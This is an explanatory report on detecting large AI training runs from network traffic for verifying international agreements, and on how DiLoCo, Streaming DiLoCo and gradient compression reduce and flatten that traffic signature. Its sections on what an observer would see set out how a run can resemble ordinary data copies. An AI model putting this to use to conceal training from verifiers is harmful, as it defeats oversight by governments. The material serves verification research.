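# Low-communication distributed training and the detection of large AI training runs from network traffic

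## How ordinary large-scale training shows up in network traffic

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that share one computation and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals for weeks or months. Someone who watches the links between the chips can usually recognize a training run from the volume, timing and direction of the traffic, without reading its content. This pattern is the run's traffic signature. Newer methods, called low-communication distributed training, weaken the signature by letting separate sites train one model while exchanging hundreds of times less data than in ordinary training, sometimes without a shared schedule. A site is a group of AI chips joined by fast local links and connected to other groups only by slower ones.

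Much of the interest in the signature comes from proposals for international agreements to limit large training runs, which governments worried about the most capable models might sign. Each government would then want to check on the others. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that this is hard because harmful and useful models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so knowing where the chips are does not show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through how to check that a country's known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. Traffic is attractive evidence for this check because the party checking compliance (the verifier) can record flows without access to the code, data or model of the party running the chips (the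 operator). Researchers also look for similar signatures in other measurements, such as the electric current that chips draw (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

### What happens in a training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which piece of text (a token) it predicts next. Training repeats a short cycle called a training step. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions were from the tokens that actually came next. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how this error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The resulting list of values, one for each parameter, is called the gradient. The training software then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

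*The Life of a Token* (2026), by Avesani, Gu and colleagues, illustrates the size of a training batch with Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The whole poem is about 125,000 tokens, some 4 percent of a single batch for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Network traffic, however, depends on the size of the gradient, which is the same however much text is in the batch. The gradient holds one value per parameter, so at 16 bits (two bytes) per value, a model with 70 billion parameters has a gradient of 140 gigabytes.

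No single chip can train a large model. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one chip would need more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB before training starts, and training needs four to ten times that much.

The simplest way to add chips is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, called a replica, and process a different share of the batch. Because their data differs, the replicas compute different gradients. If each replica applied its own gradient, the copies would diverge from the first step, and the operator would end up with several models, each trained on a fraction of the data. So the replicas average their gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps them identical. If the shares are equal, this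 average is the gradient that a single machine would have computed from the whole batch.

### How replicas combine their gradients

The averaging operation is called all-reduce: every replica contributes an update, and every replica ends with the same result. The crudest version has each replica send its whole gradient to every other one, which for eight replicas means sending it seven times. A ring does much better. The software arranges M replicas in a circle and cuts the update into M equal pieces. Each replica passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values to that piece and passes it along. After M − 1 such rounds, each replica holds one piece that contains everybody's contribution. The finished pieces then travel around the circle for another M − 1 rounds, until every replica has all of them. Each round moves 1/M of the update, so for an update of size S

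data sent per replica = 2 × (M − 1)/M × S.

The factor is 1 with two replicas and 1.75 with eight, and it always stays below 2. Adding replicas therefore raises the total traffic but hardly changes how much each one sends. A tree-shaped all-reduce moves the same average amount per replica in fewer rounds, which suits small messages. If a central server does the averaging, each replica sends S and receives S. An observer who knows the size of the model can therefore predict the gradient traffic to within a factor of about two without knowing which arrangement the operator chose. A common memory-saving variant, which splits the parameters across the chips and reassembles them when needed, generates about 50% more traffic than standard data parallelism.

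### Which traffic can cross between sites

Large runs combine data parallelism with other ways of dividing the work, and these methods place very different demands on a link. The table gives the payloads that Avesani and colleagues derive and the delays that Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) consider tolerable. The delays come from *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, a discussion draft for the body that standardizes internet protocols.

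| Form | What the operator divides | What the chips exchange | How often | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients, as large as the model | Once per step | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | The model, into successive blocks of layers | Intermediate results between neighboring blocks | For each portion of the batch, forward and back | Tens of milliseconds |
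| Tensor parallelism | Each single layer | Intermediate results within the layer | About four times per layer | Tens of microseconds |
| Expert parallelism | The specialized subnetworks ("experts") of some models | Token data, sent to the chip with the right expert and back | Four times per expert layer | Milliseconds |

Tensor parallelism is the extreme case. In Avesani and colleagues' small worked example, eight chips combine 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward half of the step, while the gradient exchange moves 256 megabytes once per step. Light in optical fiber takes about five microseconds per kilometer, so a few kilometers of fiber use up a delay budget of tens of microseconds, even without the delay that switches add. Operators keep this traffic inside one machine or one tightly connected group of machines.

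Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured models of 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that tensor parallelism made up more than 99 percent of all data exchanged. Almost none of that data needs to reach a network switch. A network observer therefore sees mostly the gradient exchange from data parallelism. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion between training jobs, reports that data parallelism accounts for 7.5 times as much of the traffic entering the data-center network as pipeline parallelism in a Llama model, and 29.4 times as much in a GPT model.

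Data parallelism is also the easiest kind to run over long distances, because it needs a lot of capacity only once per step and tolerates delay. Other kinds of parallelism usually stay local, though pipeline parallelism is a partial exception. Scher and Thiergart mention a 2023 experiment by Ryabinin and colleagues that used it to train one-billion-parameter models over links of only 500 megabits per second. Operators still generally prefer to keep neighboring blocks close together, because each block has to wait for the one before it.

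### A running example: 70 billion parameters at eight sites

Suppose eight sites train a 70-billion-parameter model together. Each site holds one replica, the gradients use 16 bits per value, and a step takes ten seconds. The chips in each site first sum their gradients over fast local links, so only one 140 GB update per site has to cross the slower links between sites. By the ring formula, each site sends 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 GB per step and receives the same amount. That is 24.5 GB per second, or about 196 gigabits per second (Gbps), in each direction.

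The 196 Gbps is an average, and the peak rate can be far higher. If the chips compute for eight seconds and exchange gradients in the remaining two, the links must carry 980 Gbps during those two seconds and are nearly idle for the rest. Well-designed software flattens this burst by sending the first gradients while the chips are still calculating the others, but it still sends the same 245 GB.

On a 1 Gbps connection, a single exchange would take 1,960 seconds, so the chips would compute for ten seconds and then wait for more than half an hour. Their compute utilization, the share of time they spend computing, would be about half a percent. Ordinary synchronous training between sites therefore requires dedicated high-capacity lines, and an operator without them has to keep the run in one place.

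### What engineers have measured on production clusters

The best early descriptions of real training traffic come from 2024, when large operators published accounts of their training networks. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) reports that Meta gave training a physically separate network, partly because its traffic was so unlike other data center traffic. Training produced few distinct flows, which were repetitive and predictable and switched on and off within milliseconds. During a burst, a single flow could fill a network card. In the abstract of *Alibaba HPN*, an @Scale conference talk, Alibaba's engineers similarly reported that general cloud computing generates millions of small flows, typically below 10 Gbps, while language-model training produces a small number of periodic bursts of around 400 Gbps on each machine.

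This pattern was a nuisance for Alibaba and Meta, since ordinary routing methods rely on having many small flows to spread around, but it is useful to an observer. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on network design, reports that ordinary data-center traffic is predictable only in bulk, whereas training traffic is also predictable in detail. Li and colleagues could calculate the volume between each pair of chips before a run started, from the model's design and the way the operator had divided it, and their measurements matched. In the production jobs they studied, which used 384 to 1,664 chips, the maximum share of each step spent on communication ranged from 20 to 55 percent, depending on the model, so the bursts last long enough that an instrument would not easily miss them.

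The flows are also symmetrical. In a ring, each replica sends exactly as much as it receives. Expert parallelism is symmetrical in a different way, even though the destination of its data depends on the text. Li and colleagues found that the return exchange mirrors the outgoing one, because every token's data has to come back to where it started, and that the backward pass repeats both exchanges.

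A large training run can repeat this pattern for weeks. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites the training of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days. At about six seconds per step, the run would have repeated nearly the same pattern about 750,000 times.

Jiang and colleagues also provide the most direct test of whether an outsider can read the signature. Their system, LLMPrism, diagnoses slow jobs on a commercial platform whose customers do not disclose what they run. It uses flow records collected by switches, not the content of the traffic. The records give each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches on its path. The software first treats chips that exchange data as part of the same job, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. It then finds the steps from the gaps between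 flows, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. Pairs of chips that exchange flows of one constant size are doing pipeline parallelism. A gradient exchange is larger and breaks up into flows of several sizes, and its end marks the end of the step.

LLMPrism identified 19 separate jobs on 2,880 chips from one minute of records, and the engineers confirmed the jobs with the customers. It also classified every communicating pair correctly on five jobs of 1,024 chips each. In another test at that scale, its reconstructed timeline was within 0.3 percent of the one logged by software inside the job.

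These results came from easier conditions than a verifier might face. The 2,880 chips belonged to a training cluster, so the software had to separate training jobs from one another but not from other kinds of work. Nobody was trying to hide a job. The engineers also knew which chips were in which machine and had records from the switches inside the data center, information that a foreign inspector would have to negotiate for.

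What an observer sees also depends on the measuring instrument. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language-model development, used counters that report once every 60 seconds, and its measurements smooth over bursts shorter than a second. Its switch counters also add up the traffic of all jobs that share the switch. With readings like these, an observer of the running example would see a steady 196 Gbps and no ten-second beat. Detecting the beat requires finer sampling but no special equipment. Avesani and colleagues identified the gradient bursts on a seven-chip cluster with tcpdump, a standard packet-recording program. On that cluster, the exchange took 340 milliseconds of each 1,390-millisecond step.

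### How inference traffic differs

Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The chips process each prompt and generate an answer token by token. Inference computes no gradients, so replicas that serve different users have nothing to average. The traffic in and out of a site consists mainly of prompts and answers, and it varies with user demand.

These quantities are small even at a large scale. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers one production service that handled 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026, taking in 35.8 trillion tokens and sending out 2.5 trillion. Scher and Thiergart's estimates allow 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of 128,000. At that rate, the year's prompts and answers come to about 81 terabytes, which one site in the running example sends in 55 minutes. Ordinary text encoding and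 packet headers would make the total a few times larger, but it would still be small compared with the training traffic. The service also took in about fourteen tokens for each one it sent out, whereas a gradient exchange sends about as much data in each direction.

Scher and Thiergart compared the traffic of 128 H100s when training a model and when serving it. A group of this size held one replica in most of Llama 3.1 405B's training. In training, the group must send roughly 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second, and receive the same amount. When serving the model, it can read about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second. The training rate is around 1.5 million times higher. They base their proposal for a bandwidth cap on this gap. The cap would be an enforced limit on the data flowing between groups of chips that permits inference but hinders training.

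The figure is much less certain than it looks, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes that uncompressed 16-bit gradients are exchanged at every step, and low-communication methods change both the compression and the frequency. The inference throughput number is scaled up from a 16-chip setup to 128 chips. Models that handle images or video also need much more capacity than text models.

Telling training from inference also depends on where the observer measures traffic. A large model serving users also runs across several chips, and tensor and expert parallelism produce fast, heavy traffic among those chips, much as in training. The two differ sharply only in the traffic entering and leaving the group of chips that holds a complete replica. Monitoring the public internet is of little use for detecting an ordinary training run because, as Fressancourt and colleagues note, training inside one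 data center, or among a few connected by private lines, need not use the internet, while inference for outside users must. The observer has to monitor the links that carry the gradients, for example with a network tap, which copies or samples the data passing over a link for a verifier.

Such links also carry innocent bulk transfers, as when operators load training data, copy models between data centers or save checkpoints, which are stored copies of a model in progress. A checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 140 GB for the weights alone, as much as a gradient, and operators save checkpoints on a schedule. But checkpoints travel only one way, to storage, and operators don't need to save one every ten seconds.

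An observer can therefore use both the volume and the timing of traffic to identify a training run. In the running example, each site sends 245 GB per step, enough to distinguish the run from text inference even with a slow counter. All eight sites send their bursts together every ten seconds, which distinguishes the run from backups and copies of similar size. The size of each exchange and its timing can change independently. Sites that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps still send 245 GB each time, while sites that compress every update still send one every ten seconds but with far less data.

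## DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each site trains its own replica of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The replicas therefore diverge between synchronizations, whereas ordinary data parallelism keeps them identical. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the method in *DiLoCo* (2023) and tested it on small language models. DiLoCo derives from federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their own private data and occasionally average the results.

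### One round of training

All replicas start a round with the same weights, θ. With M replicas and a synchronization interval of H steps, the round goes as follows:

1. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data and ends with weights θₘ. An "inner" optimizer turns each gradient into a change of the weights. This is usually AdamW, the standard choice for language models, which scales each parameter's change by the recent size of that parameter's gradients.
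2. Each replica computes its outer gradient, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This is its total movement over the H steps, with the sign reversed.
3. An all-reduce gives every replica the average, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. An "outer" optimizer applies this average to the old shared weights. It uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total u of past averages:

 u ← βu + Δ
 θ ← θ − α(βu + Δ)

5. Every replica adopts the new θ and starts the next round.

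Here α is the outer learning rate and β the outer momentum. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 throughout.

The outer gradient has one value per parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient no matter how many steps it covers. AdamW also stores two statistics per parameter, which stay at each site. When Douillard and colleagues tried sharing them as well, the traffic tripled and the model hardly improved.

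### Why momentum beats plain averaging

With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step becomes θ − Δ, which is the average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues tried this and Adam as outer optimizers, but both did poorly and Nesterov momentum did best. They guessed that this was because Nesterov's correction suits outer gradients that span hundreds of steps.

When the sites draw on the same mix of data, the outer gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles. The average of eight equally long vectors at right angles is only 1/√8, or 35 percent, as long as each of them. The part that cancels is largely noise from each replica's particular data, so the operator can move further along what remains. Momentum lengthens the step mainly in directions that persist from round to round. If some part of Δ is the same in every round, u builds up to 10Δ, and the outer step moves the weights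 by 7Δ in that direction. If a part of Δ flips its sign every round, the step settles at about 1.03Δ, hardly more than under plain averaging.

The outer step also helps when there is only one replica, with nothing to average. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, applied it to a single replica and got a loss 0.1 to 0.4 percent lower than with ordinary training at every size from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. *SNOO* (2025) describes an optimizer that uses the same step on a single worker, and writes DiLoCo's update in the same form as above.

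Momentum can also make training unstable. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, worked out the conditions for a simplified model with quadratic losses and a plainer inner optimizer. Let λ be the fraction of the remaining error that one round of local training removes on average. The average error then shrinks as long as

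0 < αλ < 2(1 + β) / (1 + 2β).

With β = 0.9 the upper limit is about 1.36, and since λ normally lies between 0 and 1, an α of 0.7 is well below it. But random variation in the data can make individual runs diverge even when the average error shrinks. The amount of noise that training can tolerate falls as β rises, and adding replicas only divides the variance by their number.

### The 2023 experiments

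The original DiLoCo models had 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, which was small even then. In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued with eight replicas for 64,000 steps at H = 500. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better.

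DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single replica with an eighth of the data reached 16.23. The comparison with data parallelism slightly favors DiLoCo, because data parallelism had to process eight times the single replica's data in very large batches. Training on the same data in eight times as many successive steps lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long.

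Increasing the synchronization interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Lost exchanges also had little effect, raising perplexity by at most 2.1 percent when each replica missed half of its exchanges at random.

Adding replicas also seemed to help, with perplexities of 15.18 for four, 15.02 for eight, 14.91 for sixteen and 14.96 for sixty-four. But each extra replica brought its own data and computation, so sixty-four replicas used eight times the resources of eight and lowered perplexity by only 0.06. This was an early sign of a problem that later work measured properly.

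### Fewer exchanges, same burst

In the running example, each site sends 245 GB per exchange. With H = 100 and ten-second steps, the sites exchange data once every 1,000 seconds, so the average rate falls from 196 Gbps to 1.96 Gbps.

The exchange itself has not shrunk. All 245 GB become ready at the same moment, and in plain DiLoCo the chips stand idle until the average comes back. To finish in two seconds, a site would still need 980 Gbps. It can also use a slower line and wait longer. If t is the time per step, V the volume of one exchange and W the capacity of the line, then

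compute utilization = H·t / (H·t + V/W).

On a 10 Gbps line the exchange takes 196 seconds and utilization is 84 percent. On a 1 Gbps line it takes 1,960 seconds and utilization is 34 percent, which is poor but far higher than the half a percent that ordinary data parallelism reached on the same line.

DiLoCo can train over a slow connection, but a much faster one keeps the chips busier. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, simulated training a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps, synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100). DiLoCo needed only 3 Gbps to keep the chips busy half the time, but 49 Gbps for 95 percent and 184 Gbps for 99 percent. An operator who has paid for thousands of chips will want them busy for close to the highest of these percentages.

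### How Streaming DiLoCo flattens the burst

Streaming DiLoCo, the subject of the same 2025 paper, makes three changes to the original.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes them separately. Each fragment still synchronizes every H steps, but the fragments start at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total amount of data exchanged stays the same. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the largest single exchange is an eighth as large as in DiLoCo. Deeper models have more fragments, and the simulated 100-billion-parameter model has 36.

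The second change lets the chips keep training while they synchronize. A site sends a fragment and trains for a few more steps until the average arrives. It then applies the outer step to the fragment's old shared weights and blends the result in equal parts with the weights it has trained in the meantime. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five, since longer delays hardly improve utilization. Sites can have different delays, which gives slower hardware some extra time, but they still follow a common schedule of steps.

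Finally, each site sends its outer gradients with four bits per value instead of 16. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so every value becomes plus or minus a power of two. The receiving side adds the values at full 32-bit precision. Rounding the values this crudely did not measurably worsen the loss. Setting some values to zero, a different way to save data, did noticeable harm.

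Douillard and colleagues compared the full Streaming DiLoCo method with data parallelism on a one-billion-parameter model, using two replicas and H = 100. Over 25 billion tokens, data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo 1.1 terabytes. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced the traffic 100-fold, and sending each number in fewer bits reduced it another fourfold. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.67 and Streaming DiLoCo 2.66, and after 250 billion tokens both reached 2.45. At four billion parameters, on a different dataset, data parallelism had a slightly lower loss, 2.25 against 2.26.

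In the simulation of the 100-billion-parameter model, each change lowers the bandwidth needed for 95 percent utilization, from DiLoCo's 49 Gbps to 11 with fragments, 5.2 when overlap is added and 1.1 when values are also cut to 4 bits. With all three changes, 1.4 Gbps is enough for 99 percent utilization, so a faster line would add little.

The required bandwidth also falls as models grow. For 95 percent utilization, the full method needs 2.0 Gbps with one billion parameters, 1.4 Gbps with ten billion and 1.1 Gbps with a hundred billion. Larger models exchange more data, but in this simulation their steps also take longer (0.1, 0.8 and 4.9 seconds), which leaves more time to send it. The required bandwidth would rise again if an operator added enough chips to keep the steps short. Even so, an observer cannot assume that a larger training run needs more bandwidth.

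### What an observer would see

In the running example, suppose Streaming DiLoCo splits the 70-billion-parameter model into 25 equal fragments. The sites then synchronize one fragment every four steps, or 40 seconds, and each site sends 9.8 GB per fragment. The table excludes any time the chips spend waiting.

| Method | Each site sends | Every | Average rate | Rate during the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
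| Data parallelism | 245 GB | 10 s | 196 Gbps | 980 Gbps for 2 s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 245 GB | 1,000 s | 1.96 Gbps | 980 Gbps for 2 s |
| Fragments only | 9.8 GB | 40 s | 1.96 Gbps | 39 Gbps for 2 s |
| Fragments and overlap | 9.8 GB | 40 s | 1.96 Gbps | 7.8 Gbps for one step, or 1.96 Gbps nonstop |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 2.45 GB | 40 s | 0.49 Gbps | 1.96 Gbps for one step, or 0.49 Gbps nonstop |

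The last row assumes that the sites exchange both their own contributions and the finished averages as 4-bit values. If the averages were 16-bit instead, the average rate would be about 1.2 Gbps.

Plain DiLoCo produces a clear repeating pattern in network traffic. The links between the sites are quiet for almost 17 minutes, then all eight sites send and receive the same large volume at once. On a slower line, each burst lasts longer at a lower rate, and the next one comes later because the chips wait during the transfer. Even a counter that reports once a minute would detect this cycle, but it would miss the ten-second cycle of ordinary training.

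A single DiLoCo burst could look like a checkpoint, except that data flows in both directions and at every site at the same time. The traffic pattern depends on how the operator does the averaging. In the 2023 experiments, a central server did it. *DiPaCo* (2024) describes this arrangement, in which every worker sends its outer gradient to the server, which then sends new weights back to all of them. An observer would see each site upload 140 GB to a single hub and then download about the same amount. Streaming DiLoCo used an all-reduce with no such hub.

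With Streaming DiLoCo, the bursts become smaller and more frequent. If the sites allow each fragment four steps to arrive, one exchange ends as the next begins, and the traffic becomes steady, with no periodic pattern. It is still heavy and flows equally in both directions. Even 0.49 Gbps is about 24 times the average rate of the chat service with some 315,000 users described earlier, if tokens are counted in the same compact way. But many legitimate activities, such as copying data between two data centers, also produce half a gigabit per second. An observer who sees only one link therefore has much less evidence than before.

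### How much quality the method costs

These savings matter only if operators can train good models this way. Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuning the learning rates and batch size for each combination. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps (H = 30), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training. They then fitted trends to the results and used them to choose settings for models of four and ten billion parameters. The table gives the change in loss relative to data parallelism with the same number of tokens.

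| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks with the size of the model. Charles and colleagues emphasize the second trend and conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism. The evidence for this is good with two replicas but weaker with more. They fit power laws of the form loss = A·N^a, where N is the number of parameters. The curves for four replicas and for data parallelism cross at roughly four billion parameters, beyond which DiLoCo should have the lower loss. Yet the ten-billion-parameter model with four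 replicas was still 0.3 percent worse than data parallelism. For eight replicas the curves cross at around ten billion parameters, but no run tested that prediction.

Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so even a 1 percent difference takes substantial computation to make up. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas has a loss 1.1 percent higher than data-parallel training. On the data-parallel curve, closing that gap would take a model about 12 percent larger and, with tokens increased in proportion, about a quarter more computation.

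### OpenDiLoCo and the price of eight replicas

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) had already repeated the original experiment independently at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers. Their 150-million-parameter model, with eight replicas and H = 500, ended at a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism. Its loss was only 0.1 percent higher.

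Reaching that result took the full 88,000 steps, however. After 44,000 steps, eight replicas were clearly behind data parallelism with the same total computation, and Jaghouar and colleagues judged four replicas more efficient for a run of that length. Adding replicas improved the final model but did not speed up early training, whereas adding chips under data parallelism does.

They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four replicas. Perplexity was 10.52 with data parallelism, 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. The losses with H = 125 and H = 500 were therefore 1.0 and 2.4 percent higher than with data parallelism. Part of the reason is that the batches were four times as large as in the smaller experiment, so at H = 500 each replica processed four times as many tokens between exchanges.

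In a demonstration, the four replicas ran in Canada, Finland and two US states, on connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites trained independently for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then spent about 300 seconds exchanging updates, or 6.9 percent of the total time. With 16-bit values, the ring formula gives 3.3 GB per site for each exchange. Averaged over the whole cycle, this is about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a video stream. The model was small, but the demonstration shows how little traffic an outside observer might see.

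The two papers' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both find that eight replicas are less efficient than data parallelism for small models on a modest budget, and that the gap can be small. Their numbers differ mostly because of their set-ups. The 150-million-parameter OpenDiLoCo run used about 370 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the 180-million-parameter model of Charles and colleagues, so it had far more time to catch up with data parallelism. But Charles and colleagues searched for the best settings for each number of replicas and exchanged updates much more often, while Jaghouar and colleagues kept the 2023 settings. At around a billion parameters and with four replicas, the penalty was 0.5 percent with frequent exchanges and careful tuning, and 1.0 to 2.4 percent with rarer exchanges and inherited settings, roughly as expected.

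The evidence conflicts on whether large models tolerate long intervals. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that larger models suffer less from rare exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite at H = 1,000, with little effect at 160 million parameters and a noticeable one at 600 million and 1.5 billion. Model size may not fully explain this, because the 160-million and 600-million-parameter models used different datasets. The interval was also well beyond the range Charles and colleagues tested. For large models, the safe reading is that only intervals in the tens or low hundreds have decent support.

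### Where the cost of more replicas comes from

Long intervals between synchronizations probably hurt training because the replicas drift apart, and averaging their parameters then produces a worse model than training them together would have. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) gives this explanation and proposes a different way of combining the outer gradients that makes larger numbers of replicas more effective.

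More recent experiments suggest that drift is only a small part of the problem. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 96 replicas on a fixed number of tokens. With AdamW, the penalty for using eight replicas was 1.7 percent at 512 million parameters, the same as Charles and colleagues had found at 550 million. With 96 replicas, it reached 12 percent. Based again on the data-parallel curve, making up that difference would take on the order of ten times the computation.

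They then had the replicas exchange results after every step, so that no drift could build up. With 64 replicas and 178 million parameters, AdamW still lost almost 10 percent, compared with 11 percent at H = 30. The cause must therefore lie within a single step. On a fixed budget, adding replicas gives each one a smaller batch and so a noisier gradient. AdamW rescales each replica's gradient before the averaging, whereas in data parallelism it rescales the average. Because the rescaling is not linear, the two orders give different results, and the difference grows with the noise.

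A different inner optimizer can therefore remove much of this penalty. At 96 replicas, the penalty was 7.7 percent with Muon, 4.4 percent with SOAP and 2.1 percent with SPlus, three newer optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. With eight replicas, SPlus had no penalty. Belilovsky and colleagues also adjusted how long past gradients influence AdamW's updates as the number of replicas grew. Earlier studies had not done this, which probably explains some of the disagreement among their results. The largest model tested had only 512 million parameters, so the same figures may not hold for a frontier model. Still, a verifier should not count on the inefficiency of many small sites as a lasting obstacle.

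### Every site still needs a whole replica

DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites but not within them. During its H local steps, each site has to run text forward and backward through the complete model on its own. If two sites shared one replica, they would have to send intermediate results over the slow link for every portion of every batch. So each site needs enough chips to hold the full model, with fast links between them. *DiPaCo* partly avoids this requirement by building a model from modules and synchronizing each module only among the replicas that use it, but that requires a different kind of model. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't avoid it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but its replicas would still have to hold and synchronize all of them.

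DiLoCo requires more memory than data parallelism. Data parallelism stores the weights and AdamW's two statistics, which take up 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 32 bits per value. DiLoCo also stores the old shared weights and the outer momentum, which brings the total to 1,400 GB. In Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep most of the extra 560 GB in ordinary computer memory because it needs only one fragment at a time.

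Inside each site of the running example, the chips that share the work on a batch still combine their gradients every ten seconds, so traffic on the links between them follows the same pattern as in any other training run. How much of this traffic reaches a network switch depends on the size of the model. In OpenDiLoCo's 1.1-billion-parameter run, each replica fit into one machine with eight H100s, so the heavy traffic never left the machine. Such a machine has 640 GB of chip memory, which is too little for the running example's 70-billion-parameter replica. That replica has to be split across several machines, which exchange data throughout every step.

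## DisTrO and DeMo: compressing every update

An operator can also exchange updates at every training step, as in ordinary data parallelism, but make each update much smaller. The replicas then have no time to diverge, but each update leaves out most of what the site computed. The idea is older than large language models. In 2014, Seide and colleagues trained speech-recognition networks with gradients of one bit per value. The best-known recent versions are DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) and DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), both from Nous Research, a company that develops open models and trains some of them on computers in different locations.

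### How to shrink a gradient

Quantization uses fewer bits per value. For example, the four gradient values 0.52, −0.07, 0.11 and −0.96 take up 64 bits at 16 bits each. Two bits per value allow only four levels, say −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Rounding to the nearest level gives 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.9, which takes 8 bits instead of 64 but makes the second value about four times too large. QSGD, which Alistarh and colleagues presented in 2017, rounds at random so that the errors cancel on average. It would round 0.11 to 0.3 about 68 percent of the time and to −0.3 otherwise, which averages out to 0.11. Quantization can't shrink a 16-bit gradient more than 16-fold as long as every value takes at least one bit.

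Sparsification goes further by sending only some of the values, usually the largest. In the example, the site might send only −0.96 and its position, and the receivers would treat the other three values as zero. Lin and colleagues' Deep Gradient Compression (2018) is a well-known early version. Sending the positions makes the message larger. In a block of 4,096 values, each position needs 12 bits, so a 16-bit value takes 28 bits to send. Sending the largest 32 values in the block therefore makes the message 73 times smaller, compared with 128 times if positions took no space.

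Low-rank approximation can compress a layer's gradient because the gradient is a matrix whose rows often resemble each other. For example, the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9) are all multiples of (1, 2, 3), so a site can send that row once with the multipliers 2, 1 and 3, or six numbers instead of nine. Real gradients need more than one such row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an approximation with 32 rows and their multipliers is 64 times smaller.

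PowerSGD, by Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), made this practical. Hugging Face (2025) puts the saving at 10 to 100 times in its slides on decentralized training. It also notes that the method works with all-reduce, because the sites can add up their compressed updates. This is harder with sparsified updates, since each site picks different positions. But Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) found in *DeMo* that PowerSGD was delicate on a language model with 300 million parameters. Using fewer than 16 rows did substantial harm, while using 32 gave a saving of about 26 times. Training also often became unstable unless the first 1,000 steps ran without compression.

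### Error feedback

A site that always sends only its largest values could neglect some parameters forever. Error feedback prevents this by keeping what compression dropped from one update and adding it to the next. If e is the stored remainder, g the new gradient and C the compression, each step runs

e ← e + g, send C(e), e ← e − C(e).

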